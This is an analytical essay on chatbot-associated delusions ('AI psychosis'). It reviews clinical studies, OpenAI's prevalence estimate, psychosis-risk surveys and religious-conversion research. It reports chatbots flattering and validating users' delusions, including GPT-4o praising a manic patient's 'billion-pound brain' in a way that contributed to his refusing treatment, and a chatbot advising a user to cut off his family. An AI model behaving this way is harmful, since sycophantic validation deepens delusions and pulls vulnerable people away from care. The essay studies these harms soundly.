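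| Role | What the chatbot does | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in someone previously healthy | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | 6 |

One patient fitted none of the roles. The 18 amplifier cases (64%) can't all have been people with long-established schizophrenia, because only 11 of the 28 patients were past their first episode. At least seven of the amplifier cases were therefore first episodes. In those cases the symptoms apparently began before the chatbot contributed, perhaps by only a few weeks.

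The zero for coauthors is odd, because a validation spiral involves developing a story over many exchanges, and the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected contain many examples of this. The likely reason is that Bergson and colleagues read clinicians' notes. A note that a patient has been discussing his mission with ChatGPT doesn't show whether the patient or ChatGPT came up with it. Bergson and colleagues say that future studies need the chat logs, and that nobody has clinically validated their rating system.

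The number of catalyst cases depends heavily on what "previously healthy" means. Twenty-five of the 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication. If any such history disqualifies someone, even a past course of antidepressants, at most three patients could have counted as catalyst cases, whatever the chatbot did.

Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, is the best-placed of the doubters. When he read about AI psychosis in the news, he expected a wave of patients, but no wave came. In Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, he says it is "very rare" for a chatbot to act as a catalyst, and he shares the worry that press reports leave out medical context. He describes a person who is already developing schizophrenia, grows suspicious and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness. He contrasts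 this with a patient whose illness is under control until a make-believe romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night. The chatbot does real damage in that case, although it did not create the illness.

The Vanderbilt figures mostly support Torous. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, or about one a month across a whole medical center, so an individual psychiatrist could easily see none. Vanderbilt's clinicians had the impression that such cases were rising, which prompted the study, according to Psychiatric News. But a rise from almost nothing to about one a month is compatible with what Torous saw.

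His objection is weaker for the milder conditions. Allan Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic, so Brooks would not have turned up in Torous's emergency department and could not have been included in the Vanderbilt count, which required a diagnosis of psychosis.

### Who drops out of a patient count

The study counted people among the 28 only if they sought care at Vanderbilt, mentioned the chatbot to a clinician who recorded it, and were diagnosed with psychosis. Suppose one in five people who spiral seek care, half of those mention the chatbot, clinicians record half of those mentions, and 56% of the remaining people get the diagnosis. The 28 patients would then represent 1,000 people who spiraled. These proportions are invented and the real ones are unknown, but people can be missed at each step, so the study's rate of 0.013% is best read as a minimum.

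Like clinical case series, these records tend to make prior illness look more important than it is, because they leave out people with no such history who recover on their own.

Reports from outside the clinic look very different. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Only 32.4% mentioned previous mental illness and 5.9% previous psychosis. Of the 102 accounts with delusions, 58 involved grandiose beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious (47 accounts). Only 16 were about a scientific or pseudoscientific discovery, so cases like Brooks's seem to be a minority that the press has covered unusually heavily.

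These percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison group. If 1% of chatbot users have had psychosis, then 5.9% among the reported cases would mean that a history of psychosis makes someone about 6 times as likely to appear in such a report. If 3% have, it makes them about twice as likely. If 30% of users have been diagnosed with a mental illness of any kind, the 32.4% would mean almost no extra risk. So a history of psychosis probably does matter, even though about 94% of the accounts don't mention one, and a history of mental illness in general may matter little. But an account that doesn't mention an illness is poor evidence that there was none, and 83 of the 185 cases had no clear delusion.

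In the other large records study, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients in the psychiatric services of one Danish region for mentions of chatbots, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The news site PsyPost reports that they found 181 notes about 126 patients, and judged the chatbot's effects potentially harmful in 38. Worsened delusions were the most common harm, with 11 cases. Others included suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and possibly worsened mania.

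Eleven patients in 54,000 is about 0.02%, close to the Vanderbilt rate. Both rates could be too low, because the studies could find only what clinicians had written down. Østergaard calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg", though he also thinks that part of the increase over time comes from staff becoming more aware of chatbots. Some patients used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, for example to understand their symptoms. The study has no comparison group of similar patients who avoided chatbots, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that chatbots caused the harm. Østergaard still considers the evidence strong enough to call chatbot use risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

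### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI can look at conversations directly, including those of people who never see a doctor. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency involving psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people.

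This number doesn't show how common AI psychosis is, though many writers have quoted it that way. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that it can't show whether these users had psychosis or delusions associated with AI. Psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots, and a person in a manic episode who uses ChatGPT will show signs of mania there even if every reply is sensible. The estimate may also miss people like Brooks, because OpenAI chose to focus first on psychosis and mania and treats isolated delusions as a less severe signal.

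OpenAI acknowledges that a system sensitive enough to catch rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones. In an invented example, 200 of a million users are in a psychotic or manic emergency. A detector catches 180 of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, or about 500 people. It flags 680 users in total, or 0.068%, but only about a quarter of them are in an emergency. A figure near 0.07% could therefore come from a true rate of 0.02%.

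Bergson and colleagues' rate of 0.013% covers more than three years and only people in care. OpenAI's estimate is about five times as high and covers a single week, so Bergson and colleagues seem to overstate the agreement when they write that their figure "converges with" OpenAI's.

*An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since passed 900 million weekly users, but it gives no new rate. Applying the October 2025 rate to the new total would give 630,000 people. That assumes the rate has not changed, and OpenAI warned in 2025 that its future measurements might not be comparable.

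### Psychosis risk among young adults

Surveys can include people who haven't fallen ill and seen a doctor. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks or skipped too many questions, 952 remained, of whom 846 had used generative AI.

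Buck and Maheux measured psychosis proneness with a 21-item questionnaire about unusual experiences. Respondents mark which experiences they have had and how distressing each one was. Buck and Maheux counted a distress score of 20 or more as elevated risk, and 241 of the 846 AI users (28%) reached it, far more than will ever develop a psychotic disorder. A clinician who interviews someone with a high score is more likely than usual to find a real risk, but only the interview can establish it.

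The high scorers were no more likely to have tried AI, but they used it more often. Buck and Maheux report the differences as odds ratios. The odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't, and the ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Response | Elevated risk | Low risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 |
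| Starts six or more conversations a day | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.10 |
| Used AI on the day of the survey | 42.7% | 30.5% | 1.70 |
| Sessions typically longer than 30 minutes | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 (not significant) |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 |
| Sees AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% | 2.52 |

People at elevated risk came back to the chatbot more often, but there is no clear sign that they stayed longer. Spirals tend to happen in very long conversations, and the survey's 30-minute cutoff is too low to distinguish sessions as long as those in the incident reports, so it may have missed a difference there.

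Buck and Maheux also wrote 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI. The high scorers were more likely to agree with every one of them, including those closest to grandiosity:

| Statement | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI can reveal that I am a special, unique or powerful person | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| AI interacts with me in a special way because of who I am | 25.7% | 7.6% |
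| AI communicates things that only I can understand | 25.3% | 7.6% |
| I have discovered hidden truths about the world through AI | 17.8% | 3.6% |

For the first statement, 68 of the 241 people at elevated risk agreed and 173 did not, against 53 and 552 in the low-risk group:

$$\frac{68/173}{53/552} \approx 4.1$$

This is a strong association, but the low-risk group is much larger. Of the 121 people who thought AI could reveal that they were special or powerful, 53 (44%) were at low risk. A warning shown only to users who scored high on the questionnaire would miss nearly half the people who hold this belief.

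Some of the association may come from how it was measured. A questionnaire about unusual beliefs should correlate with one about unusual beliefs involving AI, even if chatbots have no effect on users. Buck and Maheux acknowledge this kind of overlap. The statements are also ambiguous. A young woman who agrees that AI can reveal that she is "unique" may have a delusion, or she may just be thinking of a personality quiz she enjoyed.

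The survey is cross-sectional. Everyone answered once, at about the same time, so it can't show whether the chatbot use or the unusual thoughts and experiences came first. Someone whose thoughts have begun to race may turn to a chatbot to make sense of them. Or months of flattery from a chatbot may have led to the odd experiences that raised that person's score. Something else, such as a breakup followed by weeks of bad sleep, may also have caused both. The survey results would look the same in all three cases. Researchers would at least have to measure people before they became heavy users and follow them for months to tell these explanations apart.

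This survey is therefore more informative about how likely a spiral is to start than about the other two senses of vulnerability. People prone to psychosis have more conversations with chatbots and more often treat them as confidants, which gives a spiral more chances to begin. They might also escalate faster in any one conversation, but the survey didn't test that.

### When suspicion accompanies delusional thinking

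The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, surveyed a wider range of people for *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*. In the survey, 1,055 people from around the world completed the Peters Delusions Inventory, a 21-item measure of delusional ideas in the general population, and answered questions about their chatbot use. CIP reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

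People with more delusional ideas were more likely to look to AI for validation of beliefs that the people around them had dismissed (r = 0.37). They more often perceived the chatbot as able to sense them (r = 0.52), and were more likely to hide how much they used it from family and therapists (r = 0.42). If that last finding holds among patients, hospital records will miss some of the people the researchers are looking for.

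The users most prone to delusional thinking also felt more "patronized" by the chatbot's support (0.39) and more "suspicious" of it (0.365). They seem to distrust the praise but still want it, which at first sight counts against the premise that a user who knows the chatbot flatters will discount its praise.

The published correlations don't establish CIP's claim that these are "the same users". If seeking validation and being suspicious each correlate with delusional ideation at about 0.37, they could correlate with each other anywhere between −0.73 and 1. Perhaps some people who score high on delusional ideation seek validation while others are suspicious. A correlation of 0.365 is also modest, since delusional ideation accounts for about 13% of the variation in suspicion.

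The bigger difficulty is that this suspicion may itself be paranoid. Paranoia is a common form of delusional thinking, and a paranoid person may distrust a chatbot for the same reasons that he distrusts his neighbours. For example, a user might decide that ChatGPT is praising his theory because an intelligence agency wants to keep him talking, and this suspicion would make the theory seem more important. In the survey by Buck and Maheux, 13.7% of the people at elevated risk agreed that AI tries to control their behaviour, against 4.1% of the others. Such distrust has little in common with knowing that chatbots flatter everybody and discounting their praise. CIP also devised a scale for skepticism about AI flattery, which would be a better test, but its article gives no results from it.

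### Narcissism

A person can have a grandiose view of himself without being prone to psychosis. Psychologists study this as narcissism, a trait that involves entitlement and a need for admiration. Research on narcissism and chatbots has so far covered how people use the chatbots rather than what they come to believe, though the trait seems an obvious risk factor for a spiral driven by praise.

For *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use*, Kırcaburun (2026) surveyed 677 adults who used generative AI several times a week. He measured narcissism with four items, such as expecting special treatment, and problematic use with six, such as trying and failing to cut down. The two correlated at 0.29, and *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* reports a similar figure, 0.33. So narcissism accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation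 in problematic use. A competitive concern with status accounted for much of the link in Kırcaburun's data, and it correlated with problematic use more strongly (0.41) than narcissism did.

Few people in the sample had serious problematic use. The average score was 1.86 on a scale from 1 to 5, and Kırcaburun warns that the associations may mostly reflect differences among people with little problematic use. Like the survey of young adults, this one collected data at a single point in time.

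Narcissists might believe a chatbot that calls them geniuses, but a man who has always thought himself a genius learns nothing new from the compliment. It could transform the self-image of someone like Brooks, who left school early and had long felt capable of more. To test this, researchers would need to give people with high and low narcissism scores the same flattery and measure how much their beliefs change.

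### Lost sleep, drugs, mania and grief

Traits such as narcissism change slowly, but a person's risk can change within a week. Someone with no psychiatric history may be vulnerable for only six nights, and a questionnaire about stable traits would not detect that.

Mania is the clearest example, because a manic person has a grand idea and can stay up all night discussing it. Unlike a friend, the chatbot doesn't get tired, and the lost sleep can make the mania worse. Seven of the 28 patients at Vanderbilt had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, as many as had schizophrenia. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* advises clinicians to ask whether a patient's chatbot use clusters around insomnia, intoxication or acute stress, which is more useful than asking for total hours.

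*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case in which several of these states coincided. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, a liquid preparation of the same drug, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He was also under stress from work, gambling debts and the death of a parent a few years earlier. He talked at length with GPT-4o for what he called "post-psychedelic integration" and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected and that scientists should study it.

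He gave his doctors the transcript. In it, the chatbot sensibly told him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it also told him he had "a billion-pound brain" and offered branding ideas for spreading his message. In the emergency department he refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, citing the chatbot's advice. Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. He later accepted the drug, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". After two weeks on the ward he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas had receded, though full recovery took several more weeks.

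Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. That seems right about how the episode began. There is better evidence that the chatbot prolonged it, because the man gave its advice as a reason for refusing treatment.

*Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) also describes a case involving drugs, in which AI psychosis occurred alongside substance-induced psychosis. At Vanderbilt, though, only one of the 28 patients had substance-induced psychosis as the main diagnosis. Drugs may therefore be more prominent in published case reports than among patients in general, although a main diagnosis would not show whether someone with bipolar disorder had also used cannabis or stimulants.

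The evidence on bereavement is thinner. The delusion of the woman in *You're Not Crazy* was about a loss she was grieving, but in both her case and Shah and Morrin's, the loss was a few years old and the lack of sleep was recent. Most people have lost someone close by middle age, so we should expect old losses to appear in many case histories whether or not they contribute to delusions.

Shah and Morrin's patient had doubts even while he was ill. He asked the chatbot whether his experiences were real, what mania was and whether its answers were correct. It replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, but "you’re here, checking in, wanting care. That’s strength," treating his question about being ill as evidence that he was well. After he recovered, he gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor or other health professional.

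## Seekers: what research on religious conversion found about who joins

Sociologists of religion call people seekers if they spend years looking for a system of meaning that satisfies them. A chatbot will discuss any question at any hour and rarely disputes the user's conclusions, so seekers might be especially vulnerable to a validation spiral even when they are well and sleeping normally. Researchers have not tested this directly, but since the 1960s sociologists have studied the similar question of why a few people give up ordinary beliefs for those of a tiny religious group that nearly everyone else finds absurd.

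### Lofland and Stark's seven conditions

The most cited study of who joins is John Lofland and Rodney Stark's *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965). They studied an early West Coast American branch of the Unification Church, whose members followed a Korean messiah and expected God to restore the Garden of Eden by 1967. From early 1962 to mid-1963 they observed the group from inside and interviewed converts, relatives, workmates and people who had shown interest without joining. They had complete information on 15 of the 21 converts, whom they gave pseudonyms.

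In their model, each of seven conditions reduces the number of people who might join, and only those who meet all seven become fully committed. Three of the conditions describe people before they meet the group.

Converts had lived with a lasting, acute tension between the life they wanted and the life they had. Elmer, who worked in a plywood factory, had lasted one semester at each of two colleges. He still saw himself as a scholar and inventor, and had begun collecting materials to build a tiny helicopter for herding cattle. His workmate Merwin dreamed of a financial empire and went bankrupt over a boarding house. Minnie Mae wanted a happier marriage. Lofland and Stark admit that many people have worse troubles, but think the converts felt theirs more sharply and for longer.

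Converts also saw their problems in religious terms. Other unhappy people turn to psychiatry or political movements, but the converts knew surprisingly little about either. One former soldier, who never fully joined, moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital, unable to decide whether to understand himself in religious or psychiatric terms.

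The converts were also all seekers who had found conventional churches inadequate and had begun to look elsewhere. One man went to Religious Science in the morning and a fundamentalist church in the evening. The converts had held quite different beliefs before, but they had all assumed that spirits intervene in the world and that every person exists for a purpose.

The other four conditions concern the encounter with the group. It had to come at a turning point, such as a failed business, a failed exam or a move to a new town. The newcomer also had to form an affective bond, or warm personal tie, with at least one member. The first converts joined through existing friendships. Bertha met the leader, Miss Lee, and her neighbours Minnie Mae and Alice followed her, as did Alice's husband Merwin and his friend Elmer.

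People often grew attached to members while still finding the doctrine far-fetched. Lester, a graduate student and the most intellectual of the converts, still had objections weeks after he had turned his life over to Miss Lee. But he told an observer that she "keeps answering more and more questions that are in my mind". Allan Brooks also took his doubts to the source he doubted when he asked ChatGPT whether it was hyping him up.

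Ties to outsiders had to be weak, or the convert had to find some way around them. One newly married student had begun to believe, but the meetings embarrassed his wife. He rushed into a meeting in tears and announced that he was leaving, though he still thought the message was probably true. He did not lose all belief in it until months later.

These six conditions were enough to make someone profess belief. To give the group their time, money and labour, people also needed intensive interaction, which meant daily or even hourly contact with committed members. One woman stayed in her own apartment despite 11 months of pressure to move into the group's house. Two months after she moved in, she had gone from lukewarm belief to total dedication.

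Lofland and Stark called the seven conditions necessary and, together, sufficient, and reported that all their data fit. But they built the model from the same converts, so the fit is weak evidence for it. They mention people who met some of the conditions and didn't join, but don't say how many there were. Testing sufficiency would require looking for people who met all seven and still didn't join. According to Edward Breschel's encyclopedia entry on Lofland, Lofland later maintained that he had meant the model only as an example of how to explain conversion to one movement. By then other sociologists were testing it on other groups, including Mormons and Hare Krishnas.

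### Which conditions survived testing

Max Heirich (1977) added a comparison group, studying people who had joined the Catholic Pentecostal movement alongside a matched sample of people who had not. Greil and Rudy (1984) recount in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* that many of the Pentecostals reported high levels of tension, but this did not distinguish them significantly from the others. Frustration with one's life is apparently too common to predict much about who joins.

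The most thorough test is David Snow and Cynthia Phillips's *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (1980), which examined American converts to Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement. Snow took part in the movement for a year and a half. The study also draws on interviews with 15 core members and on 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, 330 of which were detailed enough to classify the convert's outlook, possible turning points and route into the group.

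| Condition | Finding among Nichiren Shoshu converts | Snow and Phillips's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Tension | About three past problems per person, though many noticed them only after joining | Not necessary |
| Religious outlook | 22% | Not necessary |
| Seekership | 22% at most | Not necessary |
| Turning point | 72% mentioned an event that might count | Perhaps a result of conversion |
| Bond with a member | Friends or relatives recruited 82% | Essential |
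| Weak outside ties | Outside ties often grew stronger | Not necessary |
| Intensive interaction | Constant contact with an assigned group leader | Essential |

Their case against tension is mainly that converts reinterpret their own pasts. One young man said that before he joined, "I thought I was pretty cool", and that he found out his life was "just a dead thing" only after chanting for a while. If he had then filled in a questionnaire about his earlier life, he would have reported severe tension that was partly a product of his conversion.

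The same caution applies to people who have come out of a validation spiral. The evidence that Brooks had always felt capable of more comes from a magazine profile published after his recovery. It may well be true, but he might also have come to see himself that way after months of explaining to reporters why the praise worked on him.

Snow and Phillips are less strict with the two conditions they keep. They reject tension partly because nobody knows how common it is among people who don't convert, but nobody knows how many people had a friend in Nichiren Shoshu, heard about it and declined, either. If members mostly approached people they knew, most recruits would have a friend inside even if friendship did nothing to persuade them. Intensive interaction is also hard to separate from conversion, because spending several evenings a week with the group is a large part of being a committed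 member.

Snow and Phillips's figure for seekers may also be too low. They put another 21% of the converts, who called themselves hippies, street people, wanderers or drifters, in a separate category, but some of these people were presumably looking for something. Greil and Rudy suspect that some researchers who found no seekers had not looked very hard for them.

Robert Balch and David Taylor's *Seekers and Saucers* (1977) challenges the importance of personal bonds in conversion. In 1975 a middle-aged couple who called themselves Bo and Peep toured the western United States, promising to take their followers to heaven in flying saucers. Recruits had to give up their jobs, friends and families. Balch and Taylor joined undercover and travelled with the group for seven weeks, then interviewed 31 former members six months later.

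About 35 people joined Bo and Peep's group after one meeting in Oregon. Recruits usually decided to join after less than six hours' contact with anyone in the group, and almost none had formed a close tie to a member. They got little encouragement after that. The organisers once gave nine new recruits four days to reach a post office 800 miles away, where directions to the camp were hidden in the Zip Code book, and all nine made it. At the camp, Bo and Peep discouraged friendships, and each follower was supposed to concentrate on making a private psychic connection with a being from the next level.

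Balch and Taylor attribute this to the recruits' earlier lives. Most described themselves as spiritual seekers and had already tried one movement after another, which one member compared to a "bumper car ride through a maze of spiritual trips". They moved often, owned little and had friends who thought this way of life was normal. To them, following Bo and Peep was the next step in a search they had begun years before, so they didn't need a friend to talk them into it.

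Snow and Phillips reply that these people were not really converts, because they had accepted the metaphysical world view before they heard of Bo and Peep. That is reasonable, but it makes their own claim nearly untestable, since they could dismiss anyone who joins without a personal bond as not a true convert. Even if they are right, some people are so well prepared that a stranger can get them to leave home with a 20-minute talk.

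Greil and Rudy compared ten case studies, including the original one, and found that seekership was a pattern in six and affective bonds were important in eight. Seekership was more common where the group had a bad reputation and demanded a new way of life. They think this has to do with how people come across a group. Members of a respectable movement keep their jobs and friends, and can bring those friends along. A group that cuts itself off from ordinary life mostly meets people who are already looking. Bo and Peep's followers advertised in health food stores, in head shops and around college campuses, so most of the people who came to hear them were probably already seekers.

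Greil and Rudy describe the seekers in these studies as curious about religious or occult matters. The seekers were not especially desperate, and many seem to have enjoyed the search.

### People who heard the message and left

The most useful studies for understanding vulnerability compare joiners with people who heard the same message and didn't join. Greil and Rudy describe two, both of the Unification Church, which by then recruited through workshops.

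The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found that people at a workshop scored lower on a well-being scale than matched non-members. Among attendees, those who went on to join had a stronger need for affiliation, while those who considered joining but left had more outside ties. The sociologist Eileen Barker found that converts differed in a number of cognitive and emotional characteristics from both workshop attendees who did not join and a control group with no connection to the church. Greil and Rudy conclude from her data that the importance of a person's earlier disposition may depend on how the group recruits.

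Researchers could do the equivalent for chatbots by finding people whom a chatbot had told they had made a great discovery, and comparing those who continued the conversation with those who ended it. This would measure how likely people are to escalate once such a conversation has begun.

### Converts who try out a role

Researchers have also disagreed about how active converts are in their own conversion. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) summarise two views that James Richardson contrasted in 1985. In the classic view, outside or unconscious forces convert a largely passive person. In the newer view, people convert gradually and fairly rationally, through an active search. Lofland and Stark's model contains elements of both, according to the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*. Tension pushes converts along, but they also decide to search.

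An active convert can try out the role of a believer before believing. Balch, writing again about the UFO group, argues that brainwashing isn't needed to explain the sudden changes in its members' behaviour. He argues that they had taken on a new role, which people can do without any deep change in personality or beliefs. Greil and Rudy add that Balch found persistent doubts among active members, and that another researcher thought some Hare Krishna devotees had committed to the movement long before they understood its teachings.

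Several of the chatbot cases look more like this than like passive deception. Ms. A, the woman who hoped to find an AI version of her dead brother, told the chatbot to use "magical realism energy". One of the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied began by generating fiction and came to believe that a character was sentient. In both cases the user started the performance, and the chatbot went along with it from its first reply. Typing a sentence to a chatbot also takes far less effort than the 800-mile drive a recruit to the UFO group had to make to try out the role.

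The two views also suggest looking for different people. If converts are passive, we should look for unhappiness and weakness. Curiosity, imagination and an interest in big questions may matter as much if converts are active, and someone with those traits may seem perfectly well.

### The seven conditions applied to a chatbot user

Researchers have not measured Lofland and Stark's conditions in people before a validation spiral, so applying the model to chatbots is an analogy. The examples below illustrate the analogy but don't test it.

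| Condition | For a chatbot user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tension | Carries over | Tom Millar's trauma and compensation claim |
| Religious outlook | No counterpart | Brooks's theory was mathematical |
| Seekership | Carries over for some | Ms. A was searching, Brooks was not |
| Turning point | Carries over, just as vaguely | A student was writing his master's thesis |
| Bond with a member | Supplied by the chatbot | All 19 users in the Stanford logs expressed friendship toward it |
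| Weak outside ties | Carries over, and the chatbot can weaken them | Eugene Torres cut off his family on its advice |
| Intensive interaction | Supplied by the chatbot | Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day for three weeks |

Tension and turning points are no more useful for identifying vulnerable chatbot users than they were for identifying likely religious converts in the 1970s, because nearly everyone has a frustrated ambition and nearly any month can look like a turning point afterwards.

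Chatbot users don't need a religious outlook to be drawn in, because a chatbot can use whatever vocabulary they bring. A religious group loses anyone who thinks about their problems in another way, as Lofland and Stark's group nearly lost the former soldier to psychiatry. A chatbot user doesn't have to choose between outlooks, and GPT-4o gave Shah and Morrin's patient, the man who had taken psilocybin, both grand praise and the language of therapy. If this is right, a chatbot can reach many people whom a religious group never could.

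Greil and Rudy's explanation implies that seekers fill fringe groups largely because other people never come across those groups. But hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, usually for things like recipes or spreadsheets. Brooks, for example, just wanted to know about pi. We should therefore expect seekers to make up a smaller share of people in chatbot spirals than of Bo and Peep's recruits. Seekers might still start more grand conversations than other people do, or escalate faster in them, but their prevalence in Bo and Peep's UFO group isn't evidence of that.

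The bond also forms differently. Most Nichiren Shoshu converts already had a friend or relative in the movement, while a chatbot user starts with no tie and builds one through months of ordinary help. That tie can still be strong, and the chatbot is then both the friend and the source of the doctrine, much as Miss Lee was for Lester.

### No doctrine, no congregation, no recruiter

Lofland and Stark define conversion as giving up one ordered view of the world for another. A chatbot has no creed, congregation or recruiter, so one could reasonably conclude that the literature on conversion is about something else.

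The usual argument is that the chatbot builds a doctrine out of the user's own search. Brooks made a passing remark about four dimensions, and the chatbot turned it into a named theory. Moore and colleagues often saw chatbots do this in their logs. A doctrine made this way should be easier to accept than a ready-made one. Lofland and Stark's converts needed to share only two assumptions with the group, whereas a theory built from the user's own remarks matches his views on almost everything. In Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), the philosopher Lucy Osler points out that she has a chatbot on her phone wherever she goes, while nobody has such constant access to a cult designed to agree with them. The interview gives no figures to support its title, but she is right about access. Lofland and Stark concluded that their group appealed to its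 converts no more than other unusual religions would have, and had simply been "on the scene".

The reply accounts well enough for the missing doctrine, and a recruiter may be unnecessary if the user opens the app himself, but it doesn't account for the missing congregation. When one of Miss Lee's followers wavered, other believers helped him through what they called an attack of Satan. Nobody else in a chatbot user's house believes in his theory, so beliefs formed with a chatbot might collapse more suddenly. The married student who left Miss Lee's group went on half-believing for months, while Brooks gave up his theory within about half an hour of getting a blunt answer from Gemini. But Joe Alary kept his through a stay in a psychiatric ward.

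### Spiralism

Some chatbot users do belong to a group that shares their beliefs. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes chatbot characters that Lopez calls "Spiral Personas", which became common around April 2025, mostly in GPT-4o. Their messages include claims to have awakened and frequent talk of spirals, recursion and consciousness. Users post the personas' manifestos on Reddit, start groups for them, and share "seeds", which are prompts that bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o that August, many of these users grieved as if a friend or lover had died.

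Lopez calls the shared ideas Spiralism and thinks the personas largely invented them. People with very different interests posted much the same material, and some were upset to find that others had apparently stolen their insights. This counts against both the claim that chatbots have no doctrine and the reply that the doctrine comes from the user's own search, since much of Spiralism seems to come from the model. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* suggests that the models are probably copying cultish language from their training data. But in the few full transcripts that Lopez found, the user had often started with someone else's seed prompt, so some of the resemblance may come from people copying each other.

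Lopez doesn't consider Spiralism a cult. According to Gizmodo, she points out that the AI systems are not coordinating with one another and that the humans organise themselves. But in a comment under her post, she describes users who feel "special for getting to be an early part" of a new era. Lofland and Stark's converts made a similar appeal to newcomers, telling them that those who joined early would be part of something big from the start.

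Her post is the most direct evidence that seekers are over-represented among affected users. It lists an interest in mysticism, pseudoscience or spirituality as one of the strongest apparent predictors. The others are psychedelic and heavy cannabis use, and mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury. Using a chatbot for sexual or romantic roleplay did not seem to matter, which surprised her.

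This evidence is weak. Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of possible accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and gives no counts for the predictors. She has no comparison group of ordinary ChatGPT users. She also searched for people who post mystical writing in public, who will tend to be interested in mysticism whether or not that interest makes anyone vulnerable. Suppose that 20% of spiralling users have this interest, the same share as among users in general, but that they are five times as likely as other spiralling users to post about their experience. People interested in mysticism would then make up 56% of those she found.

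Lopez's subjects also differ from the people in the clinical reports. She considers psychosis related but distinct, and says that most of the users she found had not lost touch with reality. One commenter objected that the post examines the personas' writing closely but includes little about what the humans believe. Lopez answered that she had not wanted to psychoanalyse strangers or draw hostile attention to them.

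Some of her observations count against the idea that these users were seekers. She writes that the phenomenon reached people from all walks of life, including "AI enthusiasts and those that once sneered at them". After a persona appeared, many users started projects such as founding a community or spreading a manifesto. She thought most of them had not been the sort of people to do this.

Many of the Reddit accounts have dated posts from before the persona appeared, a kind of record that conversion researchers rarely had. A later change of outlook can't alter those posts unless the user edits them. Someone could compare them with the old posts of ChatGPT users who never took up a persona, and count how many users in each group were already asking about reincarnation or the meaning of life.

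## Small steps and growing commitment

Adele Lopez thought that most of the Reddit users she described had not been the sort of people to found a community or spread a manifesto before they did so with a chatbot. One explanation from social psychology is incremental commitment, in which a person becomes attached to a belief or group through small steps, each of which makes the next easier. The person need not have been searching for anything. If people enter validation spirals this way, a user's vulnerability depends partly on what they have already done, and the same person might be easy to dissuade on the first evening but very hard to dissuade a month later.

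### The foot in the door

In the first of their classic experiments, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) telephoned housewives and asked whether a team of men could come into their homes and list every household product. Of the women who had not been called before, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap for the same caller some days earlier.

Freedman and Fraser added two more groups to test whether those women simply felt that they knew the caller. In one group, women agreed to answer questions but the caller never asked any, and 33% let the men in. In the other, women only heard about the organisation he said he worked for, and 28% let the men in. Doing the small favour seems to have mattered more than promising it or recognising the caller.

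In the second experiment, the researchers asked homeowners to put a large billboard in their front yard telling drivers to be careful. Two weeks earlier, someone else had made a much smaller request of most of them.

| Small request | Agreed to the billboard |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Display a small sign about safe driving | 76.0% |
| Sign a petition about safe driving | 47.8% |
| Display a small sign about keeping California beautiful | 47.6% |
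| Sign a petition about keeping California beautiful | 47.4% |

People who had signed even an unrelated petition were nearly three times as likely to agree to the second request, although it came from a stranger. Freedman and Fraser suggested that doing a small favour leads people to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. Salespeople had long called this getting a foot in the door.

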